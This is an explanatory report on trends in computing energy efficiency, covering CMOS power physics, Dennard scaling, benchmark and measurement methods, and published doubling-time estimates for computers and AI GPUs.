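# Trends in computing performance per watt, and whether automated design could change their rate

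## What performance per watt means and what determines it

Performance per watt is the number of operations a computer completes each second, divided by the power it draws in watts. A watt is one joule of energy per second, so the seconds cancel and the same figure gives operations per joule:

(operations ÷ second) ÷ (joules ÷ second) = operations ÷ joule

Engineers also call this quantity energy efficiency. UNIVAC I, an American computer of the early 1950s, completed 1,905 operations a second on 125 kilowatts, or 0.015 operations per joule. A consumer-electronics processor that Fujitsu released in 2005 completed 51 billion a second on 3 watts, or 17 billion per joule. The comparison is loose because an "operation" was not the same piece of work on both machines. The usual unit for AI chips is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

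Some papers give the rate of improvement as growth per year and others as a doubling time, the number of years efficiency takes to double. If efficiency grows by a fraction g each year, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g).

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 3.0 years | 10 times |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 29 times |
| 55% | 1.6 years | 80 times |

The bottom row is close to Koomey's law, the observation that computations per joule doubled about every 1.57 years from the 1940s to about 2000.

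Forecasts of AI depend on this rate because the amount of computing a power supply can support equals the power multiplied by the operations performed per joule. According to *AI energy use*, by the research group Epoch AI, the efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40% a year, while the power needed to train the largest models was doubling every year as of 2025. Together, those rates multiply operations per second by 2.8 each year. If the power supply stopped growing, computing would grow by only 40% a year. How soon that might happen is disputed. According to one of the group's newsletters, power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people think. Where power is plentiful, efficiency still lowers the electricity bill but doesn't limit the amount of computing. GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, use only about 40% of the power in an AI data center, according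 to Epoch AI, so halving their energy per operation would directly save about a fifth of the total.

### Where a chip's energy goes

Nearly all processors use CMOS circuits, which pair two kinds of transistor. In a logic gate (a circuit that computes a simple function such as AND), one kind connects the output wire to the supply voltage to signal a 1, and the other connects it to ground to signal a 0. The wire and the transistors it feeds have capacitance: they hold charge in proportion to voltage. To turn a 0 into a 1, the gate fills that capacitance from the supply. To turn it back, the gate drains the charge to ground, and the energy ends up as heat. One full cycle costs C × V², where C is the capacitance and V the supply voltage. For a whole chip this gives

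switching power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Activity is the share of the chip's capacitance that charges and discharges in an average clock cycle, and frequency is the number of clock cycles per second.

Voltage matters most because power depends on its square. A chip that switches 100 nanofarads per clock cycle at 1 volt and 1 gigahertz draws 100 watts. At half a volt and the same clock speed, it would draw 25. But gates slow down at lower voltage. If the clock speed also has to drop by half, the chip draws 12.5 watts and does half the work, so it performs four times as many operations per joule as before. The lower voltage accounts for all of that gain, because the slower clock reduces power and performance equally. If the work can be split in two, two of these slower chips can match the original's performance on 25 watts.

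Each further increase in speed takes more energy than the last. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues calculated the best voltages for a simple gate at different speeds. The same small gain in speed took about 60 times as much additional energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. Whole processors followed the same pattern. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) compares Intel's i486 with its later Pentium 4, after factoring out the improvement in transistors. The Pentium 4 was about six times as fast but drew 23 times the power, so each instruction took about four times the energy.

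Leakage adds to switching power because a transistor passes a little current even when it is off, whether or not the chip is doing useful work. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that a transistor leaks about 1 attojoule (10⁻¹⁸ joules) in the 100 picoseconds it takes to switch, while switching a gate takes 100 attojoules or more. But even in a busy machine, a gate is in transition only about 1% of the time, so a transistor leaks some 100 attojoules between switches, as much energy as the least demanding switch takes. The same paper estimates that a 16-bit floating-point operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). At that rate, one joule would be enough for nearly 7 trillion operations, not counting the energy needed to move data. Even that is far from the Landauer limit, the minimum heat that erasing a bit must release.

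### Dennard scaling and Moore's law

For decades engineers reduced capacitance by making transistors smaller, and for part of that time they reduced voltage too. The recipe came from Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Divide every length in the transistor by a factor κ, including the thickness of its insulating layer. Divide every voltage by κ as well, and multiply by κ the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct. Voltage and distance have shrunk together, so the electric field inside the transistor stays as it was and the device behaves as before. The rest is arithmetic:

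- Current falls by κ.
- Capacitance falls by κ, because the area shrinks by κ² while the insulator gets thinner by κ.
- The delay of a gate, voltage × capacitance ÷ current, falls by κ.
- The power of each gate, voltage × current, falls by κ², and so does its area.

Power per unit of chip area therefore stays constant, however many gates the chip holds. Energy per switch, C × V², falls by a factor of κ³. Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by building transistors in two sizes, one five times as large as the other. When they rescaled the axes of the smaller transistor's current–voltage curves by a factor of five, the curves nearly matched those of the larger one.

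One generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, has typically corresponded to a κ of 1.4. The table compares one such step under Dennard's rule with one at constant voltage.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gates per unit area | × 2.0 | × 2.0 |
| Gate speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Power per unit area at full speed | unchanged | × 2.0 |

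If a generation takes two years, better transistors alone double the number of switches per joule every 1.4 years in the first case and every 4.1 years in the second.

The industry followed the rule only from about the mid-1990s to the early 2000s. Horowitz and colleagues show that microprocessors ran at 5 volts for four generations before that, starting in the early 1980s, because the switch to CMOS had saved so much power that nobody needed to lower the voltage. The voltage then fell roughly in step with transistor size until it stalled at the 130-nanometer generation (180 nanometers for the fastest processors).

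Leakage caused the stall. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold, and its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold. Lowering the supply without losing speed therefore means lowering the threshold too. The threshold is an energy barrier, and heat gives electrons a spread of energies, so a few always have enough to leak across. That spread depends on temperature, not on the size of the transistor. Expressed as a voltage, it is kT/q (Boltzmann's constant times temperature, divided by the electron's charge), or about 26 millivolts at room temperature. According to the National Research Council, leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. When thresholds were around 800 millivolts, leakage was low enough that they could be reduced, but a cut from 800 to 300 would multiply it by about 100,000.

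Past a certain point, lowering the threshold voltage adds more leakage power than it saves in switching power. The best compromise puts leakage at about 30% of switching power, and designers have since aimed near that ratio. Dennard and colleagues had already identified the obstacle in 1974, writing that the behavior of a transistor below its threshold "does not scale as desired". Cooling the chip would help, but for most computers the refrigeration uses more power than it saves.

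Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, not their energy use, although Moore expected smaller circuits to run faster for the same power per unit area. Moore (1965) observed in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each had doubled about every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975, Moore revised the forecast to a doubling every two years (Computer History Museum, *1965*).

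Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law needed Dennard scaling, since a chip that kept gaining transistors without it would eventually melt. That holds for chips that run every transistor at full speed. But *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019), which covers 4,031 processors released since 2000, found that transistor counts kept rising after voltage stalled. It also found that GPUs from most generations stayed between 1.2 and 1.8 watts per square millimeter, and concluded that Dennard scaling had broadly held until the newest ones. These figures are based on thermal design power, the power a manufacturer rates a chip and its cooling for, and the paper credits part of the result to designs that stop the clock in idle blocks or lower voltage and frequency when they can.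 Constant power per unit area is therefore weak evidence that the transistors themselves still followed Dennard's rule. Doubling the number of transistors also does not imply doubling performance per watt.

### Number formats and accelerators

Operations per joule also depend on how many bits represent each number. The common floating-point formats run from FP64, with 64 bits, through FP32 and FP16 to FP8 and FP4. Some bits hold an exponent, which sets the range of sizes a number can have, and others hold a fraction, which sets its precision. Fewer bits mean fewer gates and wires to switch. V0XNIHILI's *Functions to compute energy per operation on a chip* reproduces Mark Horowitz's estimates of 0.03 picojoules for adding two 8-bit integers and 0.1 for adding two 32-bit ones. Multiplication benefits more, because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the fraction's length.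 Google's BF16 format exploits this by combining the exponent of FP32 with a fraction of only 7 bits. Norm Jouppi of Google explains that FP16 lacked the range Google's software needed, and that multiplying in BF16 and summing in FP32 gave identical results with less multiplier hardware. One chip therefore has several figures for performance per watt, and if a trend switches from FP32 to FP8, part of the measured gain comes from doing less precise work. Even at a fixed format, performance per watt depends on the market a chip is designed for. Sun and colleagues note that gaming GPUs usually have one FP64 unit for every 32 FP32 units, while GPUs for scientific computing have one for every two.

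An accelerator is a chip designed for one class of work, here mainly the matrix arithmetic of AI. GPUs and Google's TPUs are the main examples. Most generations of TPU contain grids of 128 by 128 units that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. The chip-analysis site XPU.pub reports that Google doubled both dimensions in the sixth generation. Accelerators save energy largely by leaving out steps that general-purpose processors perform. A general-purpose processor writes intermediate values to storage and reads them back, while a specialized circuit can pass each value straight to the unit that uses it next. In data that the National Research Council reprinted, which were already old in 2011, specialized chips were about a thousand times as energy-efficient as general-purpose ones made with similar manufacturing technology. A separate study estimated that a climate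 supercomputer would need 2.5 megawatts with custom chips and 179 with general-purpose processors, a factor of about 70. The obstacle to using specialized chips was the cost of designing them, then $20–50 million for a typical chip.

### From idea to working chip

That cost arises over a series of stages, starting with architecture. A team writes down what the chip must do and sets targets for power, performance and area (PPA), which designers trade against each other. It then decides which units to include, how much memory to provide and which number formats to support. The largest energy savings start at this stage. Horowitz and colleagues argue that restating a problem so that the chip has less to compute can reduce power by orders of magnitude, more than any other method. They add that no tools existed for this in 2005, because it takes insight into the particular application.

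Engineers next describe the circuits in code at the register-transfer level (RTL). The code specifies which values the chip stores and what logic transforms them between clock ticks. Engineers can reduce activity at this stage, for instance by stopping the clock in idle blocks.

From here software does most of the construction. In 1965 Moore wondered whether "design automation procedures could translate from logic diagram to technological realization", and to a large extent they now do. *AutoEDA* (2025) describes the first step, logic synthesis, in which a program turns the RTL into a graph of simple logic functions, reorganizes the graph to shorten delays, and maps it onto the manufacturer's library of ready-made gates. The output is a netlist, which lists the gates and their connections.

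Physical design turns the netlist into a layout. *OpenLayout* (2026) divides it into five steps:

1. Floorplanning assigns regions of the chip to the large blocks.
2. Power planning lays out the grid that supplies current.
3. Placement gives every gate a position.
4. Clock-tree synthesis builds the network that carries the clock signal.
5. Routing draws the remaining wires in layers of metal.

Shorter wires have less capacitance, so a layout that shortens them saves energy. Each design step constrains the next, and *VeriLoC* (2025) notes that engineers often repeat placement and routing many times.

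Throughout this process, engineers also do verification, which means checking that the design does what the specification requires. They simulate the RTL on test inputs, prove some properties mathematically, confirm that the netlist matches the RTL, and check the layout for timing and for the factory's rules. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification takes 60–70% of development cost and schedule. Projects in a 2024 survey averaged, at their peak, more than 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers, and the designers also spent half their time on verification. Siemens EDA, which makes design software, surveyed 604 people on chip projects for its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) and reported a lower share, roughly half of project time.

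When the layout passes its final checks, the team sends it to be manufactured, a step called tape-out. Engineers then test the finished chips. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) describes a course in which students first run their designs on reprogrammable chips, because a design can pass simulation and still fail in hardware. Professionals face the same problem. In a 2026 Siemens EDA survey, only 5% of respondents designing custom chips said their first manufactured version had succeeded, down from 14.4% in 2024. The others had to correct the design and pay for another round of manufacturing.

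## How performance per watt is measured

Published figures for performance per watt differ in the work and the energy they count. The work may be the maximum performance listed on a datasheet, the solution of a standard problem or a reply to a user. The energy may be that used by one chip, a server, a rack of servers or a whole building. Counting less of the surrounding equipment makes chips easier to compare, but counting more of it brings the figure closer to the electricity the operator is billed for.

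### Peak performance over rated power

The simplest method divides a chip's peak performance by its thermal design power (TDP), using datasheet figures rather than measurements. It covers the chip and the memory packaged with it, but none of the equipment around them. Peak performance is the number of operations all the chip's units can complete in one clock cycle, multiplied by the clock frequency, so it leaves out the time a chip spends waiting for data. NVIDIA uses the boost clock, which the chip reaches only when power and temperature allow, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Because datasheets go back so far, the paper could compare 102 GPUs released from 2007 to 2025.

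A manufacturer can make a chip look more efficient by quoting its performance in a smaller number format or by counting operations that the chip skips. Since 2020, NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have been able to skip zeros in matrices where at least two of every four neighboring values are zero. This feature, called sparsity support, doubles the theoretical rate, but only for data with that pattern.

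Thermal design power (TDP) is a poor measure of the power a chip actually uses. Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024) write in *MLPerf Power* that TDP is a thermal limit that often greatly overstates real use. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a textbook that puts TDP at about two-thirds of peak draw. Both can be true because a chip may briefly exceed its TDP but average less. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found that servers with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs averaged at most 76% of their rated power, even in heavy training. Estimates based on rated power were off by 27–37%.

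### Standard benchmarks with metered power

The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP64), divided by the power they draw. Frontier, an American supercomputer, performed 1.19 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 22.7 megawatts, or about 53 billion operations per joule. The power measurement includes the computing servers (nodes), the network between them and any cooling inside the machine, but not the building's cooling.

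TOP500's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology* defines three quality levels for power measurements. It is a release candidate for version 2.0 of the rules, which the list adopted in January 2016, according to Feng (2020).

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes to meter | usually a tenth; 40 kW is enough | at least an eighth | all |
| Network | metered or estimated | metered or estimated | metered |
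| Period | the whole calculation | the calculation and the full run | the calculation and the full run |
| Meter error allowed | 5% | 2% | 1% |

Sites that meter only some nodes must choose them at random, and may not swap in parts that use less power.

Under the earlier, looser rules, a site measuring at Level 1 could meter as little as one node in 64, for a fifth of the calculation. Scogland, Azose and colleagues showed in *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements* that sites could report better efficiency by choosing when to measure. On GPU machines, power falls toward the end of a Linpack run as the unsolved part of the problem shrinks. L-CSC, a German cluster then first on the list, drew 63.9 kilowatts in the first fifth of the calculation and 46.8 in the last. Its operators could have reported 23.9% better efficiency by choosing the most favorable interval. The operators of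 another cluster, TSUBAME-KFC, did choose an "optimal" interval in 2013 and cut their measured power by 10.9%.

Metering the whole calculation closes that loophole, but others remain. Of the 267 power figures submitted for the November 2014 list, 233 were derived rather than measured. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Green HPC* that sites still report their own results, with almost no independent checks. Sites may also submit a separate run tuned for efficiency instead of speed. Adjusting voltage and clock frequency alone could improve L-CSC's efficiency by 22%.

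SPECpower, from the industry consortium SPEC, has the longest record of any benchmark for single servers. The server runs a Java program at ten levels of load, from 100% of its maximum down to 10%, and then sits idle but ready. The score is the sum of the ten throughputs divided by the sum of the eleven power readings, so servers that use little power at low load score higher. A power analyzer between the wall supply and the server takes the readings, with an uncertainty of 1% or better. Incoming air must be at least 20 °C, and vendors may change only settings that they document and support. SPEC (2012) rules out comparisons with servers that run on direct current, because the loss from converting alternating current happens outside them.

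The vendor still chooses which configuration to test. *Some observations on the SPECpower_ssj2008*, a 2009 blog post, compares two results for the same Sun server, which scored 600 operations per second per watt with 8 gigabytes of memory and 478 with 32. The benchmark barely used the extra memory, since throughput at full load rose by only 3%, but the memory drew power throughout.

MLPerf Power applies similar rules to machine learning. Its unit is samples per joule, where a sample might be one image to classify. For inference (running a finished model), an external analyzer meters the whole system for at least 60 seconds. This is impractical for training on large clusters, so submitters use the clusters' own sensors and may estimate the power of network switches. The measurement covers only the main computation and excludes data preparation, storage servers and the building's cooling. Excluding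 the building's cooling favors liquid-cooled machines, because an air-cooled server's measured power includes its fans.

Tschand and colleagues also leave out building overhead, because they cannot verify it and an efficient building could make it harder to spot an inefficient computer. Submitters may tune their software and use smaller number formats as long as the model stays accurate enough. In comparisons of similar hardware, software tuning raised efficiency by up to 28% and smaller formats by up to 70%. These gains are real, but counting them as progress in chips would overstate the trend in chip efficiency.

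### Useful output per joule

For language models, a natural unit of output is the token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes at each step. Tokens per joule rises with any energy saving, including savings from software that reaches the same answer with fewer operations. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) argues that MLPerf Power misses features specific to language models, such as how the work is split among chips. *TokenPowerBench* reports joules per token for each phase of a reply. It needs no external meter, so it is cheap to use but depends on the machine's own sensors. Some studies count only the energy used by the GPUs, while others count that of the whole server.

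Tokens per joule means little unless the response speed is also fixed. A GPU usually handles requests in batches, so it can fetch each part of the model from memory once and use it for the whole batch. Larger batches save energy but make each user wait longer. Batch size can also affect energy use in training, where no user is waiting. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on an eight-GPU H100 server with 512 images per batch, then with 4,096. Power rose from 4.7 to 6.3 kilowatts, but the run took 5 hours instead of more than 26, and energy fell from 123 to 30 kilowatt-hours.

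A vendor could quote tokens per joule at a batch size that makes replies too slow for most users. A fair comparison uses the same model, prompt length and tokens per second for each user. Published results often differ in these respects. Two sets of measurements for the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, gave about 580 and 3,600 requests per kilowatt-hour.

### Energy per request in a running service

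Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected that pair of figures in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They set the measurement boundary at the data center. They measure electricity use at the power supplies of every machine serving Google's Gemini assistant, including idle machines kept for surges in demand. They then multiply the total by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity a building uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, and divide by the number of requests. They exclude networks outside the data center, users' devices and model training.

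In May 2025, the median text request to Google's AI used 0.24 watt-hours: 0.14 for accelerators, 0.06 for supporting processors and memory, 0.02 for idle machines and 0.02 for data center overhead. Counting only accelerators, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centers, gives 0.10. A company that published the smaller figure without saying what it covered would look more than twice as efficient. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT request but didn't say what it included, so it can't be compared with Google's.

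The choice of average matters too. Google ranks its models by energy per request and reports the average for the model that serves the middle request. A few very long requests use a disproportionate share of the energy but hardly affect that figure, so multiplying it by the number of requests would not give total energy use. Energy per request is also a poor measure of hardware efficiency. Google's figure fell 33-fold in a year, mostly because the models changed.

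### An H100 on paper and in practice

The table uses the H100 to show how much these choices affect performance per watt. NVIDIA rates the chip at 700 watts and 989 trillion FP16 operations a second without sparsity. The other three inputs are assumptions.

| Step | Calculation | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance over TDP | 989 ÷ 700 | 1.41 |
| The program uses 40% of peak | × 0.4 | 0.57 |
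| The server draws 1.5 times the GPUs' rated power | ÷ 1.5 | 0.38 |
| The building draws 1.2 times the servers' power | ÷ 1.2 | 0.31 |

The factor of 1.5 can be checked against a server that Latif and colleagues tested. Its eight GPUs have a combined rating of 5.6 kilowatts. The whole server drew 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model, 1.41 times the GPUs' rating, and 8.43 kilowatts in a stress test, 1.51 times. The manufacturer rates the whole server at 10.2 kilowatts, which would make the factor 1.82. For the building, AI Energy Score, a project that rates models' energy use, suggests a factor of 1.2, while Google's data centers average 1.09. The final figure rises to 0.37 with factors of 1.41 and 1.09, and falls to 0.26 with 1.82 and 1.2.

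Together, the two assumed overheads multiply the chip's power by 1.8. Google's figures imply a factor of 1.72, but they include idle machines, which the example ignores. The 40% figure has a larger effect than either overhead and is harder to check. Latif and colleagues report 93% GPU utilization in language-model training, but they measured the share of time the chip was running anything, even if few of its units were busy.

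### Fitting a trend

To estimate a doubling time, analysts usually assume that efficiency E grows exponentially with the year t, so that its logarithm follows a straight line:

ln E = a + βt

A regression finds the values of a and β that minimize the sum of squared errors between the line and the data. Annual growth is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. For the top NVIDIA GPU of each year, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 performance per watt of TDP grew by 55.4% a year. That corresponds to a β of 0.44 and a doubling time of 1.57 years.

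Scatter around the line makes β uncertain. Multiplying the standard error of β by ln 2 ÷ β² gives the uncertainty of the doubling time, which is reported as a 90% confidence interval. The same error in β therefore makes the doubling time much less certain when the trend is slow. An error of 0.05 shifts the doubling time by about 0.18 years when β is 0.44, but by 0.87 years when β is 0.2. The interval doesn't account for errors that push all the data the same way, such as TDP ratings that became steadily less realistic.

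The result also depends on which products the analyst includes. Record-holders show the best that designers could do, but each point depends on a single machine. A sample of all products is larger, but it weights rarely bought cards the same as bestsellers. Del Sozzo and colleagues tried both approaches and found that FP16 performance grew by 68.7% a year among the top GPUs and 62.3% among all 102. TDP also grew faster among the top GPUs, so growth per watt was nearly the same in both groups. Their record-holders were the fastest chips, whereas a Green500 trend usually follows the most efficient machines.

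Mixing number formats can make the doubling time look considerably shorter. Suppose efficiency at a fixed format doubles every two years, for a gain of 32 times in a decade. If the series starts in FP16 and ends in FP4, and each halving of the bits doubles efficiency, the apparent gain is 128 times and the doubling time is 1.4 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues make this objection to "Huang's law", a popular claim about the speed of NVIDIA's progress, which they say gives nearly double the rate they find. Their own series also mixes formats to some extent, because NVIDIA's GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016 and the earlier points are FP32 figures. Over longer periods, it also becomes unclear what counts as an operation. AI Impacts repeats Koomey's trend in *Electrical efficiency of computing* (2018) but says it does not know how he measured "computations".

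The gap between paper and practice affects the trend only if it changes. Suppose real efficiency is always a fraction k of the paper figure. Then

ln(kE) = ln k + ln E

and the whole line moves down by the same amount without changing its slope. The H100 loses 78% of its paper efficiency in the example above, but if every earlier chip lost 78% too, the doubling time would be the same. If k instead grows or shrinks at a steady rate γ, the slope becomes β + γ. Take a paper trend that doubles every two years while utilization falls from 50% to 30% over a decade. Real efficiency then doubles every 2.35 years.

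Benhari and colleagues found that the share of peak performance that the top supercomputer achieves on Linpack has fallen over the years. Among the top NVIDIA GPUs, FP16 performance per unit of memory bandwidth has grown by 30% a year, so programs limited by memory bandwidth probably reach a shrinking share of the peak. Building overhead matters less because PUE cannot fall below 1. Going from 1.2 to 1 would raise efficiency by 20%, and no further gain from PUE would be possible.

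Idle power has fallen while power at full load has risen. The Sun server with 8 gigabytes drew 174 watts when idle and 226 at full load. A Lenovo server in results that SPEC (2026) published drew 118 watts when idle and 696 at full load. From the Sun server to the Lenovo, operations per joule at full load doubled every 3.0 years, while the SPECpower score, which includes light loads and idling, doubled every 2.7 years.

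## The long-run trend in computers and AI chips

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher then at Stanford University, published the longest record of computing efficiency in 2011 with Stephen Berard, Marla Sanchez and Henry Wong. It runs from ENIAC, an American vacuum-tube computer of the 1940s, to the machines of 2009. Over those six decades, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.57 years, for a total gain of roughly a trillionfold. This trend became known as Koomey's law.

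### Koomey's law

*Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (Koomey, 2010) calculates each point in the series by dividing the number of computations a machine completes in an hour at full load by the electricity it uses in that hour. The performance figures came from a 2007 history of computing costs by the economist William Nordhaus, and Koomey used benchmarks to place newer machines on the same scale. A "computation" is therefore a unit of Nordhaus's index, which had to cover machines with very different instructions.

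The power figures are better than those behind most later trends because they are measurements rather than ratings. For early computers, Koomey used surveys that the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories published between 1955 and 1964. For later ones, the group measured old machines at Microsoft's computer archive, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a collector's archive and the basement of Koomey's in-laws. The machines ran at full load, and for portables Koomey subtracted the screen's power.

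A straight line fitted to the logarithm of efficiency over time explains 98% of the variation, but it covers several technologies that improved at different rates. The efficiency of vacuum-tube computers doubled every 1.35 years. Efficiency then jumped with the switch from tubes to transistors, and that of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009.

A close fit over such a wide range is also weak evidence about the rate in any one decade. Between 2000 and 2009, doubling every 1.57 years would give a 53-fold gain, while doubling every 2.6 years would give an 11-fold gain. That difference is easy to miss on a chart that spans a factor of a trillion.

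Koomey also found that the performance of a personal computer doubled every 1.5 years, the same rate as its efficiency. The power each machine drew must therefore have stayed roughly level. Koomey's explanation is that the same changes made computers both faster and more efficient. For example, a smaller transistor moves fewer electrons over a shorter distance, and a smaller vacuum tube has less capacitance.

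### Computers after 2000

The 2011 paper did not look at the years after 2000 separately. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reanalyzed the same data and found that energy efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000. Annual growth had fallen from about 55% to 31%, and the gain over ten years from 80-fold to 14-fold. Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, which fits the timing because supply voltages stopped falling in the early 2000s.

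The original data covered only nine years after 2000, so an independent check was useful. The chipmaker AMD, which had little reason to exaggerate a slowdown, supplied figures for its own processors from 2008 to 2016 that lay almost exactly on the 2.6-year line.

In a 2016 article, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD argued that peak efficiency is the wrong measure for most computers. A laptop runs at full load for a tiny fraction of the year, so it uses most of its energy in idle, standby and sleep modes. They proposed a measure of "typical-use" efficiency that includes these modes, and found that it improved faster than peak efficiency from 2008 to 2016.

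A made-up laptop shows why the two measures can diverge. Suppose it draws 30 watts at full load and 5 watts when idle, and runs at full load for 2% of the day. It uses 14 watt-hours a day computing and 118 idling. A new processor that halved the laptop's full-load power without slowing it down would raise the day's computations per kilowatt-hour by only 6%, while halving the idle power would raise them by 80%.

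The savings from cutting idle power are limited, however. If the laptop used no power when idle, its typical-use efficiency would be about nine times as high as at the start, and after that it could improve only as fast as peak efficiency. Typical-use efficiency also matters less for AI chips, because operators keep them busy. Google attributed only about a twelfth of the energy per request to its Gemini assistant to idle machines.

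### Early estimates for GPUs

Published doubling times for GPU performance per watt range from about one and a half to four years. The longest comes from Sun and colleagues, whose data include 1,929 GPUs that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA released from 2000 to 2019. They divided each chip's theoretical performance by its thermal design power (TDP) and found that the ratio doubled "around every three to four years". They give no fitted slope or margin of error. Their sample includes gaming cards and low-end products as well as data center chips, and they used each chip's sustained base clock instead of its boost clock.

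*Trends in machine learning hardware*, a 2023 Epoch AI study by Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, narrowed the sample to GPUs used for machine learning and estimated that their performance per watt doubled every 3.0 years.

A year later, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gave a faster rate, a doubling every two years, but only for leading GPUs and TPUs. The most efficient chip on the list was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion FP16 operations per joule, ahead of NVIDIA's H100 at 1.4 trillion. The MTIA is much slower, however, at 180 trillion operations a second compared with the H100's 990 trillion, according to Epoch AI's hardware table. At that speed and efficiency, the MTIA must draw less than 100 watts. The most efficient chip in a given year can therefore be very different from the fastest, and the trends for the two groups may differ.

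### The MIT study of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT FutureTech studied a single product line in more depth. They chose NVIDIA's data-center GPUs because NVIDIA sells over 90% of such chips and because the expensive models tend to get new features first. From their 102 GPUs, they also picked each year's top performer, defined as the one with the highest average of FP16, FP32 and FP64 performance among those with a known launch price. That left 18 chips. The price requirement probably made little difference, since only one NVIDIA chip changed when they dropped it for a comparison with other vendors from 2017 on.

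Del Sozzo and colleagues' main methodological choice is when to start using tensor-core figures. A GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores, each do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. A tensor core multiplies small matrices. The first version, in the V100 of 2017, multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third in a single cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Del Sozzo and colleagues use each chip's CUDA-core figure until tensor cores support the number format, and the tensor-core figure from then on, so they switch in 2017 for FP16 and in 2020 for FP32.

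The FP16 performance per watt of the top GPUs grew by 55.4% a year, doubling every 1.57 years, from 2 billion operations per joule in 2007 to more than 2 trillion in 2024. The gain came from higher performance, since thermal design power (TDP) also rose by 8.6% a year, from 171 watts to 1,100. For FP32, dividing the growth in performance by the growth in TDP shows that performance per watt grew by about 45% a year, doubling every 1.9 years.

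Among all 102 GPUs, TDP grew by only 4.6% a year. A standard plug-in card can draw at most about 300 watts, and 60 of the chips are rated between 200 and 300. Performance also grew a little more slowly across the 102 GPUs, so FP16 performance per watt again doubled about every 1.6 years. If every program could use sparsity, the doubling time would be 1.39 years.

Memory improved much more slowly. For the top GPUs, the amount of data the chip can read from memory each second, per watt, grew by 19.4% a year, doubling every 3.92 years. That growth includes a one-time jump in 2016, when NVIDIA adopted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. The first HBM model had more than twice the bandwidth of the best GPU of the previous generation. The efficiency of a program that spends most of its time waiting for memory would have doubled closer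 to every 3.92 years than every 1.57 years.

#### Double precision

Scientific simulations often need FP64, and the results for FP64 depend on how much FP64 hardware NVIDIA put in each model. The study separates GPUs with more than eight FP64 cores per block of cores from those with eight or fewer. In the 66 chips with more than eight, FP64 performance grew by 40.1% a year. The ranges given in the paper imply that their FP64 performance per watt grew by 32–34% a year, doubling about every 2.4 years. In the 33 chips with eight or fewer, FP64 performance per watt doubled only every 5.19 years.

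Even the 2.4-year figure overstates recent progress. NVIDIA's FP64 performance peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then declined. The B300, NVIDIA's best GPU of 2025, has so few FP64 cores that the study excludes it from the group of GPUs with more of them, so the trend line omits the sharpest fall. AMD's best GPU of that year had 63 times the B300's FP64 performance and used 1.27 times the power. NVIDIA chose to devote less of the chip to FP64 because the AI customers who buy most of these GPUs do not need it.

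### Why the doubling times differ

| Source | Machines | Measure | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey | All computers, 1946–2009 | Computations per kWh | 1.57 |
| Koomey | Vacuum-tube computers | Computations per kWh | 1.35 |
| Koomey | Personal computers, 1975–2009 | Computations per kWh | 1.5 |
| Koomey | Computers after 2000 | Computations per kWh | 2.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,929 GPUs, 2000–2019 | Operations per joule, no tensor cores | 3–4 |
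| Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos | GPUs used for machine learning | Operations per joule, no tensor cores | 3.0 |
| Epoch AI | Leading GPUs and TPUs | FP16 per watt | 2 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Top NVIDIA GPU of each year, 2007–2025 | FP16 per watt | 1.57 |
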